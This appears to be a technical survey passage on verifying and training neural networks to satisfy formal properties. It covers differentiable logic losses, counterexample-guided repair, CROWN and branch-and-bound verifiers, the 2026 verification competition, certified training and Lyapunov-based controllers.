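Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, propose a logic (QLL) that gives up idempotence, but only by a fixed amount. The comparison a ≤ b becomes a − b, which is negative when the comparison holds with room to spare. For two losses A and B,

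A and B = (1/p) log(e^(pA) + e^(pB))

A or B = −(1/p) log(e^(−pA) + e^(−pB)).

These are smooth versions of the maximum and the minimum, and they approach the exact ones as p grows. "A and A" evaluates to A + (log 2)/p, and both parts always affect the result.

With smoothing, the loss for an "or" can be negative even when every alternative fails. For the four turns above, p = 5 gives −0.01, as if the network obeyed the rule, while p = 10 gives 0.08, close to the exact value of 0.1. Training can continue below zero, but a negative loss doesn't establish that the rule holds. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues have not proven a bound that links the loss to the rule.

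### The data points are not enough

Flinkow and colleagues train on a weighted sum of two terms:

mean over all examples (x, y) of [ λ L(x, y) + (1 − λ) max over x′ in the box of R(x′) ].

L is the ordinary loss, R is the loss computed from the rule, and λ sets the balance between them. The second term is the min-max objective of adversarial training, with R in place of the usual loss.

Evaluating R only at the data points, without a search, would take much less computation, but the rule may apply to very few of them. In *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024) used data for a household robot and a rule about what it should do near a child. For 98% of the data points, no child was close enough for the rule to apply. Even within the region where the rule applies, a network can satisfy it at a few points and violate it between them. Network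 A has a margin of 1 at −1, 0 and 1, so a rule loss computed only at those points would leave its counterexample in place.

Adding random inputs from the region to the training data doesn't fix this. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) found that networks trained on randomly altered images held up even worse against a search for counterexamples than networks with ordinary training.

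Experiments by Flinkow and colleagues show how much a network's compliance with a rule can differ between random inputs and inputs found by search. Their first rule, for MNIST digits, is that no output may change by more than 0.05 if each pixel changes by at most 0.3. They trained a small network for 100 passes through the data and measured how often it obeyed the rule.

| Training | Correct labels (%) | Random inputs that obey (%) | Searched inputs that obey (%) |
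|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3 | 85.6 | 0.5 |
| With DL2 | 97.0 | 98.1 | 92.4 |
| With fuzzy logic | 86.3 | 99.2 | 92.2 |

In random tests, the ordinary network mostly obeys the rule, but a search finds violations around almost every digit. Training with either logic helps greatly, though the fuzzy logic lowers accuracy by 13 points and DL2 by only 2.

The second case is a controller for a gliding drone modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. The drone should follow a straight line downwards, and it steers by shifting its centre of mass. The network takes six numbers, which describe the drone's position, speed and pitch, and returns one number between 0.181 and 0.193. A high output makes the drone pitch down and a low one makes it pitch up. Flinkow and colleagues trained a separate network for each of four rules:

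1. Far above the line, the output is at least 0.187.
2. Close to the line and at a suitable pitch, the output is between 0.184 and 0.19.
3. Just above the line, moving fast and pitching down quickly, the output is at most 0.187.
4. Close to the line, the output changes by at most 0.3 times the change in the input.

| Rule | Ordinary training, random inputs (%) | Ordinary training, searched inputs (%) | DL2, searched inputs (%) | Fuzzy logics, searched inputs (%) |
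|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.9 | 34.4 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| 2 | 23.4 | 0 | 95.3 | 82.8 to 85.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 95.3 | 92.2 |
| 4 | 57.8 | 0 | 71.9 | 93.8 |

After training with any of the logics, every random input passed, so random tests no longer showed a difference between them. All the percentages are multiples of 1/64, so the test set apparently had only 64 inputs, and the gap between 95.3% and 92.2% would be two inputs. Training with a rule also made the controller less accurate. Its typical error was between 5.5% and 18% of the output's range, compared with 3% after ordinary training.

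### How many of these rules can a verifier prove?

The figures for searched inputs depend on how strong the search is, so Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues added a verifier, Marabou, and compared QLL with DL2, STL and four fuzzy logics. They trained every network five times, with the same settings for each logic, and tested it in three ways. The first test is a search with the loss used in training, and the second is a search with the QLL loss for every network. In the third, Marabou has 30 seconds per image, on a random part of the test set, to prove or refute the rule.

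The table shows two of their rules. The first is the usual robustness property, which requires the correct label to keep the highest score when each pixel of an MNIST digit changes by up to 0.2. The second is for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes and shoes, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. It requires a piece of clothing to score higher as its correct label than as any kind of footwear, and the reverse for footwear. The figures are percentages of images, with p = 5 for QLL.

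| Rule | Logic | Survives a search with the training loss | Survives a search with the QLL loss | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | None | – | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correct label | Gödel | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Correct label | DL2 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 |
| Correct label | STL | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 |
| Correct label | QLL | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 |
| Clothing or footwear | None | – | 35.8 | 19.0 |
| Clothing or footwear | DL2 | 99.8 | 61.8 | 31.0 |
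| Clothing or footwear | STL | 99.8 | 56.2 | 25.8 |
| Clothing or footwear | QLL | 99.0 | 99.0 | 87.2 |

A search with a different loss finds counterexamples for the Gödel network on nearly every MNIST digit, but a tester who reused the Gödel loss would conclude that this network is the most robust of the five. The problem is again a badly chosen loss, but here the same poor search had also supplied the training examples.

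Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues attribute much of the difference to flat losses. The DL2 loss and the fuzzy losses stop changing once the rule holds, so a search that starts at an image where the network obeys the rule has a gradient of zero and can't move. The QLL and STL losses keep falling below zero, so they still have a slope there. Results on a simpler rule support this explanation. That rule requires only that the correct label's score stay above a fixed threshold, so it contains no "and" or "or", and QLL and STL give the same loss. With changes of up to 0.1 on MNIST, Marabou proved the rule for 93.4% of images after training with either of them, compared with 24.2% after training with DL2.

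This comparison may be unfair to DL2, whose designers, Fischer and colleagues, search for counterexamples by lowering the loss of the rule's negation. The negation of "the score is at least 0.7" is "the score is below 0.7", and its DL2 loss is positive and has a slope wherever the score is above 0.7. The QLL comparison instead raises the loss of the rule itself, which is flat at those inputs. Part of DL2's disadvantage could therefore come from the search rather than the logic, although DL2's training step would still stop as soon as the rule holds.

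The results also vary a lot between runs. Over the five runs, the standard deviation is 23 percentage points for QLL's 46.0% and 22 for DL2's 10.4%. Marabou could not decide another 30% of images for QLL on MNIST. The networks are tiny, with two convolutional layers of four and eight channels, because verification would otherwise take too long. None of the logics worked well for a rule about photographs of dice, which requires the network to report exactly one face of each opposite pair. The test set had only 68 photographs, and Marabou proved the rule for 14.7% of them with QLL, 6.2% with ordinary training and about 3% with DL2 or Gödel logic.

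Training for a stricter rule than the one to be proved can also help. Casadio and colleagues trained one Fashion-MNIST network to limit how much its output changes, and another to limit that change in proportion to the change in the input, which is stricter. Marabou proved the looser limit for 65.8% of images on the first network and for 100% on the second. It could not prove the stricter limit for any image on either network.

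### Repairing a network one counterexample at a time

Training with a rule loss lowers the number of violations but has no natural end point. Counterexample-guided repair keeps going until a verifier finds nothing wrong:

1. Find a counterexample x₁ to the property.
2. Add the condition h(x₁) ≥ 0 to a list.
3. Retrain, looking for the weights with the lowest training loss among those that meet every condition on the list.
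4. Look for a new counterexample, add it to the list and retrain. Stop when a verifier proves that there is none.

Adversarial training discards its counterexamples after each step, whereas this list only grows. The property amounts to infinitely many conditions, one for each input in the region, and the list contains only some of them. Boetius and colleagues point out that the lowest training loss possible under the list is therefore no higher than the lowest possible under the full property. If the network that reaches this loss also satisfies the full property, no other network that satisfies the property has a lower training loss. When the retraining finds only the best weights nearby, the same holds among nearby weights.

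Zavatteri and colleagues use a variant that turns counterexamples into training data. Suppose a rule requires an output of at most 0 for any input of at most 0, and the verifier finds that the network outputs 10 for the input −3. The program computes the nearest acceptable output, which is 0, and adds the pair (−3, 0) to the data. It also samples new points around the pair and keeps those that obey the rule. Then it trains a network from random weights.

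Zavatteri and colleagues trained a robot network on 11,050 examples rated by people. The network takes 28 numbers that describe a room and rates how suitable eight actions are. One rule requires that mopping the floor be the least suitable action when a child is within 0.6 metres. Another compares two scenes and requires that mopping near a person never get a higher rating than mopping near an animal. They tried five network shapes and three learning rates, and all 30 runs ended with a proof.

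Training on the child rule took 16 to 65 rounds and hardly changed the error on test data. For the rule about people and animals, 12 of the 15 runs needed at most 11 rounds, but the other three took 62, 97 and 136. The longest of these lasted more than 14 hours and added 118,480 artificial examples to a training set of 8,840. The final network obeys the rule, but its test error rate rose from 0.06 to 0.161.

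### Does the repair loop always end?

Zavatteri and colleagues acknowledge that the loop could run forever, but argue from learning theory that it ends with high probability. Their argument seems incomplete, because learning theory of this kind limits only the share of inputs on which a network fails, and a single failing input keeps the loop going.

Boetius and colleagues have firmer results, which depend on the model, the region and the kind of counterexample. In the first case, the verifier is assumed to always return the worst violation.

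**The loop must end for linear models** if the region is a box or another bounded shape with flat sides. A linear model's margin is lowest at a corner, and there are finitely many corners, so the verifier eventually returns one that is already on the list. The retrained model meets the condition at that corner, so its lowest margin is at least zero and the property holds. The same argument covers a single ReLU, or a single neuron with an S-shaped output, on a box, if the verifier picks a corner when several inputs tie.

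**The loop can run for ever if the region is unbounded.** Boetius and colleagues show this with a small network that has one adjustable weight, θ. The property covers every real number x, and the margin is

h(x) = ReLU(θ − x) + ReLU(−θ) − 1.

The training loss is ReLU(−θ), which is zero unless θ is negative. Suppose θ starts at 1. The margin at x = 1 is −1, the lowest possible. Raising θ to 2 fixes this input without increasing the training loss, but the margin at x = 2 is then −1. Raising θ to 3 moves the problem to x = 3, and so on. Setting θ to −1 would satisfy the property everywhere, but each round of the loop moves θ further from that value.

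For an ordinary network on a bounded region, which includes the image and aircraft properties in the first section, the question was still open when Boetius and colleagues wrote. The argument about corners fails because the worst violation can lie anywhere inside the region and can move whenever the weights change. The example with the unbounded region doesn't apply either, because it needs counterexamples that move away without limit. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) applies the same loop to controllers that learn by trial and error. Here too, if the loop uses a verifier, the result is safe once the loop ends, but it may not end.

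Even for linear models, the result is weaker if the verifier stops at the first counterexample. Let the margin be h(x) = θ − x for x between 0 and 1, and suppose training picks the θ closest to zero that satisfies the property at every counterexample found so far. The property holds on the whole interval only if θ is at least 1. If the verifier returns the worst violation, x = 1, retraining sets θ to 1 and the repair is complete. But a verifier that may return any counterexample could return 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, approaching 1/2. Retraining sets θ to each of these values in turn, so θ stays below 1/2 and the repair never finishes.

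This failure depends on each repair doing no more than necessary. If every repair had to leave a margin of 0.01, each new counterexample would lie at least 0.01 beyond the last one, and the loop would end within about 100 rounds. A margin can also help when a loop stalls because the training loss has reached zero but verification still fails. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) describes such loops and ties the training margin to the one the verifier requires.

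### Which counterexamples are worth paying for?

In theory, then, the worst violation is the best counterexample to repair. Boetius and colleagues tested whether finding it is worth the extra computing time. They repaired the same networks with two versions of one verifier, one that stopped at the first counterexample and one that continued to the worst. The tests included 50 repairs of an MNIST network and 34 of collision-avoidance networks.

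On both kinds of network, using the worst violations took fewer rounds more often than not. But each round took longer, and in most cases the version that stopped early finished the repair sooner. On two sets of smaller networks, the total times usually differed by less than 30 seconds. The endless sequence in the linear example occurs only if every choice of counterexample is unlucky, and this problem did not arise in the experiments.

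A falsifier takes even less compute, so Boetius and colleagues used PGD to find counterexamples for the MNIST network and called the verifier only when PGD found no more. This made repair considerably faster. However, the verifier often found counterexamples that PGD had missed, so a single run could not prove that the repair had succeeded, and several more rounds followed. In those cases, a loop with only a falsifier would have stopped the first time PGD found no more counterexamples, leaving a network that still violated the property.

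For linear models, one can skip the loop. If the worst violation is always at a corner, one can impose the condition at every corner from the start and solve a single optimisation problem. Boetius and colleagues did this for 100 small regression models that predict where a record is stored in a database. With the tighter of two error limits, the direct method repaired 72% of the models. It finds a solution whenever one exists, so the other 28% could not be repaired. Two earlier programs that use the loop repaired only 58% and 30%, so they failed on some models that could have been repaired.

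A neural network has no such shortcut, so the loop has to run a verifier at least once. Verification took a small part of the total time in most of Zavatteri and colleagues' runs, but their networks had at most 100 hidden ReLUs. In one run, on a network with ten layers of ten ReLUs, it took 5,772 of the 8,863 seconds. The training method also affects verification time. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that a quadrotor model was five times faster to verify when training had lowered the verifier's own bounds than when it had used counterexamples.

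## How do search and proof work together?

To prove a property, a verifier needs a lower bound L on the margin that is above zero for the whole region. Quick methods often give an L far below the true lowest margin, so most of a verifier's work goes into raising L. Searching for counterexamples can save much of that work.

### Interval bounds

The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), sends a whole box of inputs through the network at once. For each number that the network computes, it keeps a lowest and a highest possible value. Suppose a neuron computes 2p − q + 1, where p lies between 0 and 1 and q between 0 and 3. The result is lowest when p is 0 and q is 3, which gives −2, and highest when p is 1 and q is 0, which gives 3. A ReLU then turns the range from −2 to 3 into a range from 0 to 3. For a layer with weights W and constants b, the rule is

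new centre = W × (old centre) + b

new half-width = |W| × (old half-width),

where |W| is W without its minus signs. The whole calculation takes about as long as running the network twice.

Interval bounds are always correct but often loose, because the method treats numbers as independent even when they come from the same input. The wide dent of networks A and B is an example. Its tent is ReLU(v + 1) − 2 ReLU(v) + ReLU(v − 1), with v = (x + 0.5)/0.4. Between x = −0.5 and x = −0.1, v runs from 0 to 1, so the first ReLU lies between 1 and 2, the second lies between 0 and 1, and the third is 0. Interval arithmetic combines the highest value of the first with the lowest value of the second, which gives an upper bound of 2 for the tent. But those values occur at different inputs, v = 1 and v = 0, and the tent never rises above 1. The resulting lower bound on the margin is 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6,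 while the true lowest margin on this stretch is 0.2.

On the whole interval from −1 to 1, the same arithmetic gives −19.4 for A and −15.8 for B. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, draw a small two-input network whose lowest margin is 0.3 and whose interval bound is −0.6, so the network has the property but the method can't prove it. The errors also build up with depth. In the networks they measured, most layers of weights widened the box by a factor of 10 to 100, while a ReLU layer shrinks it by only about half.

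### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method that many current verifiers build on, keeps more information by bounding each quantity with linear functions of the input instead of two fixed numbers. Between x = −0.5 and x = −0.1, both active ReLUs stay on one side of zero, so the tent is (v + 1) − 2v, or 1 − v. The terms in v partly cancel, the highest value is 1, and the bound on the margin is exactly 0.2.

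A ReLU whose input z can fall on either side of zero is not linear, so CROWN encloses it between two lines. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. On the whole interval, v runs from −1.25 to 3.75. Putting the upper lines in for the first and third ReLUs of the wide tent, and the lower line for the second, gives

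tent ≤ 1.875 + (1.5 − 2α)v.

With α = 0 this is at most 7.5, no better than interval arithmetic. With α = 1 it is at most 2.5, and with α = 0.75 the terms in v cancel and the bound is 1.875. A version called α-CROWN adjusts all such slopes by gradient steps to make the final bound as tight as possible. This is also a search, but every slope it can try gives a correct bound, so a poor search can only weaken the proof.

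The extra effort helps more on some problems than on others. On 512 MNIST digits with changes of up to 0.08, *Veriphi* (2026) proved robustness for 62% with CROWN, at 0.18 seconds per digit, and for 65% with α-CROWN, at 0.22 seconds per digit.

### Branch and bound

To keep the arithmetic short, the rest of this example bounds each tent as a unit, with a height between 0 and 1. On the whole interval, this gives the bounds from the first section, −1.0 for A and −0.7 for B, which leave both networks undecided. These bounds are too low because they allow both dents to be deepest at the same input, although the dents are in different places. Cutting the interval at 0 puts the dents in separate pieces.

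| Piece | Lower bound, network A | Lower bound, network B |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| −1 to 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0 to 1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

Every input is in one of the two halves, and both bounds for B are above zero, so this single cut proves that B has the property. For A, the cut proves the property on the left half but not on the right. A search of the right half can find x = 0.7, where the margin is −0.2, which refutes the property. The cut also helps the search, because a random start now lands in the narrow dent with probability 1/10 instead of 1/20, and the wide dent can no longer trap the search.

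Branch and bound repeats this until nothing is left:

1. Take a piece of the region from a list, which at first contains only the whole region.
2. Compute a lower bound on the margin for that piece. If it is above zero, the piece is done.
3. Otherwise, look for a counterexample in the piece. If there is one, stop: the property is false.
4. Otherwise, cut the piece in two and put both parts on the list.
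5. If the list is empty, the property is true.

Splitting up the input region works for a network with five inputs, but for an image with 3,072, halving every coordinate just once would give 2³⁰⁷² pieces. Verifiers for image networks therefore split on a ReLU. In one piece the ReLU's input z is zero or more, and in the other it is negative. The ReLU is linear in each piece, so it no longer loosens the bound. β-CROWN includes these conditions in the linear bounds. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines it with α-CROWN and handles many pieces in parallel on a graphics processor. As in exact search, the number of pieces can still double with each ReLU.

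### Searching before proving

A verifier can't prove a false property, and without a search it can only keep splitting until a bound happens to expose a violation. *Veriphi* measured how much a search shortens verification on 512 MNIST digits with changes of up to 0.1. Running a search before α-CROWN cut the average time per digit from 1.21 seconds to 0.22, including 0.08 for the search. The search refuted the property for only 40% of the digits, but the average time fell by 82%, so those digits had probably taken α-CROWN longer than the rest.

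Charon, a verifier published by Anderson and colleagues in 2019, runs PGD on each piece of the input region to look for a counterexample before it tries to bound the network's output there. It refuted 123 of 585 properties of image classifiers. Reluplex refuted one of them, and ReluVal, which splits and bounds regions but doesn't search for counterexamples, refuted none.

The bounds can in turn guide the search. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, point out that standard branch and bound processes pieces in the order they are created. In their example, the bound for the whole region is −2.1, and the first cut gives two pieces with bounds of −2 and −1.8. The standard order splits both and reaches a counterexample after computing seven bounds. Their tool, Oliva, splits the −2 piece first and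 reaches it after five. Oliva also gives priority to pieces that have been cut more times, because their bounds are tighter and a low bound is more likely to reflect a real counterexample. One version starts by picking some unpromising pieces at random, in case the bounds are misleading.

On 690 verification problems, Oliva was up to 25 times faster than earlier tools for MNIST networks and up to 80 times faster for CIFAR-10 networks. The gain comes mainly from false properties. If a property is true, the verifier has to prove every piece anyway, so the order in which it checks them makes little difference.

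### Knowing when to stop

Search also supplies U, the lowest margin found so far. If only a verdict is required, the verifier can stop as soon as U is zero or below. To find the worst violation, it can discard any piece whose lower bound is at least U. On network A, the input 0.7 gives U = −0.2. The lower bounds are 0.2 for the left half and −0.2 for the right, so neither half contains a margin below U. The input 0.7 is therefore the worst violation, and the verifier can stop.

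In borderline cases the loop may never finish. Suppose the narrow dent were exactly 1 deep, so the margin was zero at 0.7 and positive everywhere else. No piece containing 0.7 could have a bound above zero, however small the piece. The search would have to land on 0.7 exactly, since even at 0.7001 the margin is 0.002. Anderson and colleagues solve this by counting any input whose margin is at most a small positive number δ as a counterexample. They prove that Charon then always stops, provided that each cut shrinks the pieces by at least a fixed factor and that the bounds tighten as the pieces shrink. A reported counterexample may therefore be a near miss with a margin of up to δ, but a report that the property is proved remains reliable.

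### Choosing where to split

A failed proof can help the verifier choose where to split next. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) starts from the linear function that bounds the margin from below. Over a box, this function is lowest at a corner, which the verifier finds by applying the FGSM step to the bound instead of the network. It then runs the real network at that corner. If the margin there is zero or below, the property is false. If not, the bound is too low at that corner, and the looseness comes from at least one ReLU.

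Li and colleagues give an example with two ReLUs that affect the output equally. The input of the first ranges from −2 to 18, and that of the second from −4 to 4, so a rule that splits the widest range would choose the first. Suppose the inputs are 8 and 0 at the corner where the proof failed. The line that bounds the first ReLU from above is 0.9z + 1.8, which gives 9 there instead of the true value of 8, an error of 1. The line for the second is 0.5z + 2, which gives 2 instead of 0, an error of 2. Splitting the second ReLU therefore removes twice as much error at that corner. Li and colleagues report that choosing splits by this error needs fewer pieces and less time than established rules on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

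They considered using PGD for the same purpose but rejected it, because when a PGD search fails, the input it returns satisfies the property, even according to the bounds. Charon does use PGD's result. It uses a learned rule to choose how precise a bound to compute and where to cut the piece, based on the best input's distance from the centre of the piece, its margin, the size of the gradient there and the size of the piece. The cut can go through the middle of the piece, through the input PGD found, or anywhere in between. Anderson and colleagues tuned the rule on only 12 collision-avoidance properties and then applied it to image networks.

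Charon solved 2.6 times as many of the 585 questions as ReluVal. Part of that gap comes from the 123 refutations, but even on the true properties, ReluVal solved only 35% to 70% as many as Charon, depending on the network. This is some evidence that the learned rule helps, but the two tools also compute their bounds differently.

### How far does a minimal tool get?

The 2026 competition included a test of how much the more complex methods add. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple. It runs PGD, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN once each on the whole region, without ever splitting it, and stops without an answer if neither proves the property. The table compares it with some of the other twelve tools, using counts from Ladner and colleagues.

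| Tool | Benchmarks | Violations found | Properties proved | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (first place) | 24 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck (second) | 25 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT (third) | 24 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT (fourth) | 22 | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
| Bright (seventh) | 11 | 1,022 | 1,026 | 0 |
| SuperSimple (ninth) | 17 | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many violations as the winner but proved only 27% as many properties. NeuralSAT found slightly fewer violations than SuperSimple but proved three times as many properties. Plain search is enough to find most of the known counterexamples in this competition, and the main advantage of the sophisticated tools is that they can prove more properties.

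The counts allow only a rough comparison. The organisers counted the tools on different numbers of benchmarks, which are sets of related questions, and the sets vary widely in size. One set, about classifying sentences, has 1,080 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, so a tool's total depends heavily on how it did there. The selection of questions also works against simple methods. The proposers of the CIFAR-100 set removed the images that plain CROWN could prove, and for a set about vision transformers they also removed those for which PGD found a counterexample within 1,000 restarts. On an ordinary collection of images, SuperSimple would probably settle a larger share.

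SuperSimple's 14 incorrect results are a more serious weakness, since the competition deducts 150 points for each incorrect result and awards only 10 for a correct one. Vibecheck had no incorrect results, although its two developers had the AI coding assistant Claude Code write it over two months.

The stronger tools combine search and proof. NNV samples inputs first, then tries a series of bounds that get tighter but slower to compute. Agate runs its search at the same time as its branch and bound.

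### Training a network to be provable

The verifier's task also depends on how the network was trained. Instead of the loss at a searched input, certified training lowers a bound on the loss over the whole region. The true worst-case loss lies between the two:

loss at the searched input ≤ worst-case loss ≤ bound on the loss.

In the basic version of certified training, each training step uses interval bounds to pass the whole region around a photograph through the network. The step computes a lower bound on the correct label's lead over each wrong label, calculates the loss from these bounds, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. If the loss becomes low enough, the property is proved for that photograph with no further work.

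Certified training can greatly reduce the number of ReLUs that a verifier may have to split. Müller and colleagues counted these ReLUs, whose input could fall on either side of zero somewhere in the region, according to interval bounds. In a CIFAR-10 network with ε at 2/255, they made up 65.5% of all ReLUs after adversarial training and 1.2% after certified training with full boxes.

Networks A and B show how this can reduce accuracy. Let a and c again be the depths of the wide and the narrow dent. The property holds if both are below 1, as they are in network B. But the bound for the whole interval is 1 − a − c, so certified training keeps making the dents shallower until a + c is below 1, perhaps with depths of 0.5 and 0.4. If the dents help the network fit its data, it loses accuracy to rule out an input with both dents at once, even though no such input exists.

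In a deep network, this pressure applies at every layer, because the width of the final box is roughly the product of the growth in each layer. Training can keep that width small only by keeping the weights small and switching ReLUs off. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) finds that training with full boxes makes interval bounds closely match the network's true range, but that this tightness sharply reduces accuracy and is generally unnecessary for robustness.

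Müller and colleagues note that training with tighter bounds, such as CROWN's, has usually produced worse networks. They cite earlier work that attributes this to the loss becoming much harder to minimise.

### A smaller box or a mixed loss

Müller and colleagues instead kept the crude interval bounds and made the box smaller. Their method, SABR, uses a search to decide where to put it:

1. Choose a half-width for the small box, for example 5% of ε.
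2. Run PGD in the full region and take the input with the highest loss.
3. Centre the small box on that input, moved inwards if necessary so that the box doesn't stick out of the region.
4. Send the small box through the network with interval bounds, and train on the resulting loss.

On network A, suppose the small box has a half-width of 0.1 and PGD finds x = 0.7. The box runs from 0.6 to 0.8, where the wide tent is zero, so the bound is 1 − c. Training on this bound pushes the narrow dent to become shallower but puts no pressure on the wide one. SABR would become adversarial training if the box had zero width, and ordinary certified training if the box were full-sized. Müller and colleagues also prove that, under an assumption that fits trained networks, the box leaving a ReLU layer grows more than proportionally with the box entering it. Halving the small box therefore reduces the error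 by more than half.

Because SABR uses interval bounds, its box still grows exponentially from layer to layer. As a result, SABR tends to restrict the early layers too little and the late ones too much. *TAPS* (2023) describes a method that sends the full region through only the first part of the network as a box, then runs PGD inside the resulting box to find the worst values for the rest of the network. A combined version, STAPS, starts with SABR's small box instead of the full region.

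De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, found that something simpler does about as well. Their MTL-IBP computes both losses and mixes them with a weight w between 0 and 1:

(1 − w) × (loss at the searched input) + w × (bound on the loss over the full region).

For network A, with −h(x) as the loss and 0.7 as the searched input, this comes to c − 1 + wa. With w = 1, training pushes equally hard on both dents. With w = 0.01, it pushes a hundredth as hard on the wide dent as on the narrow one. On CIFAR-10, the best results came with w around 0.5 for ε = 8/255 and between 0.001 and 0.01 for ε = 2/255.

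The table gives CIFAR-10 results that De Palma and colleagues collected. Certified accuracy is the percentage of photographs that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the label. SortNet is a network designed to limit how fast its output can change as its input changes.

| Method | Unaltered, ε = 2/255 (%) | Certified, ε = 2/255 (%) | Unaltered, ε = 8/255 (%) | Certified, ε = 8/255 (%) |
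|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full boxes (IBP) | 68.1 | 56.2 | 48.9 | 35.0 |
| SABR | 79.9 | 63.3 | 52.4 | 35.1 |
| STAPS | 79.8 | 63.0 | 52.8 | 34.7 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.1 | 63.2 | 53.4 | 35.4 |
| SortNet | 67.7 | 56.9 | 54.8 | 40.4 |

For perturbations of up to 2/255, adding a search raised accuracy on unaltered images by about 12 points and certified accuracy by about 7. At 8/255, it raised ordinary accuracy by about 4 points and hardly changed certified accuracy. The three methods that use a search perform about equally well. De Palma and colleagues conclude that the exact formula for combining the two losses matters less than having a parameter that controls the balance between them and tuning it carefully. They tuned theirs on the test images, which they describe as common practice, so the figures are probably a little too high.

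The setting whose loss comes closest to the true worst case does not always produce the best network. De Palma and colleagues estimated the worst-case loss by running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each score difference. The best network at 2/255 was trained with a loss above this estimate, and the best one at 8/255 with a loss below it.

These networks also need a better verifier. When Müller and colleagues trained networks with full boxes, they could prove nearly as much with interval bounds as with branch and bound. As they shrank the boxes, interval bounds proved less and less, while branch and bound at first proved more because the networks had become more accurate. With very small boxes, branch and bound also began to prove less.

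### How much can one prove today?

For the 2026 competition, Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 categories. Ladner and colleagues give the results:

| Images and ε | Network | Unaltered (%) | Certified (%) | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 658 |
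| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21 | 27.81 | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 401 |

The verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 images (5%), and those images alone took nearly 35 days of computing. Kaulen argues that verification is becoming a bottleneck, and the first two rows support this. The wide network's certified accuracy is almost 6 points lower than the standard network's, but the wide network also has more than twice as many timeouts. If all the undecided images were robust, the standard network would reach 72.6% and the wide one 74.6%. The wide network may therefore be the more robust of the two, but nobody can tell with the present tools and time limit.

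At ε = 8/255 the verifier is not the main obstacle, since counting every timeout as a success would raise the standard network's score only from 35.5% to 36.8%. The best adversarially trained network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 73.7% at the same ε, and labels 93.7% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 57.2% for the standard network. A stronger search could still lower the 73.7%, but not the 35.5%, as long as the verifier is sound. Some of the gap also comes from training data, since the RobustBench leader was trained on 300 million synthetic images. The older network of Mądry and colleagues, trained without them, labels 87.1% of unaltered photographs correctly. By that comparison, requiring a proof lowers ordinary accuracy by about 30 points, although the two networks also differ in design.

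Proving robustness for the adversarially trained networks directly would avoid this drawback, but De Palma and colleagues write that it can't be done in a feasible time. With two thirds of the ReLUs undecided, branch and bound has too many pieces to examine. The gap was wider still on ImageNet in 2023. Adversarially trained networks kept 57.7% accuracy under a search with ε at 4/255. The best certified accuracy De Palma and colleagues reached was 13.3%, on shrunken photographs with ε at only 1/255.

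## Is a cheap search enough in training if a proof follows?

If a sound verifier checks the finished network, a weak search during training can't lead to a false claim of safety. When the search misses a counterexample, the proof fails and the developers have to train again. But a poor search could still waste time, or produce networks that have the property but take far too long to verify. Researchers have compared search methods on neural controllers that have to bring a machine to rest. These controllers usually have two to eight inputs, so a verifier can often cover a large part of the machine's possible states, rather than just a tiny box of inputs around one photograph.

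### A quantity that has to fall

For example, a motor at the pivot of a pendulum is meant to balance it upright using limited torque. The pendulum's state x consists of its angle θ from upright and the rate ω at which θ changes. A controller network reads the state every 0.05 seconds and sets the torque. The region of attraction is the set of states from which the pendulum ends up upright and at rest.

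A method that Lyapunov published in 1892 finds such states without simulating whole trajectories. It needs a function V, similar to an energy, that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. With x⁺ for the next state, the requirement is

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x),

where κ is a small positive number. If κ is 0.1, V drops to at most 0.5% of its starting value in 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, and the state closes in on the target.

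A suitable V is hard to find. Suppose the pendulum is at rest at θ = 0.1 radians, and one step of torque gives it a speed of −0.2 radians per second, towards upright. The usual simulation updates the angle with the old speed, so θ is still 0.1. If V is θ² + ω², it rises from 0.01 to 0.05, and the starting state is a counterexample. If V is θ² + 0.2θω + 0.05ω², it falls from 0.01 to 0.008, and the same state passes. A counterexample can therefore mean that V is unsuitable, even when the controller is acting correctly. Training adjusts both the controller and V, which is often a neural network too.

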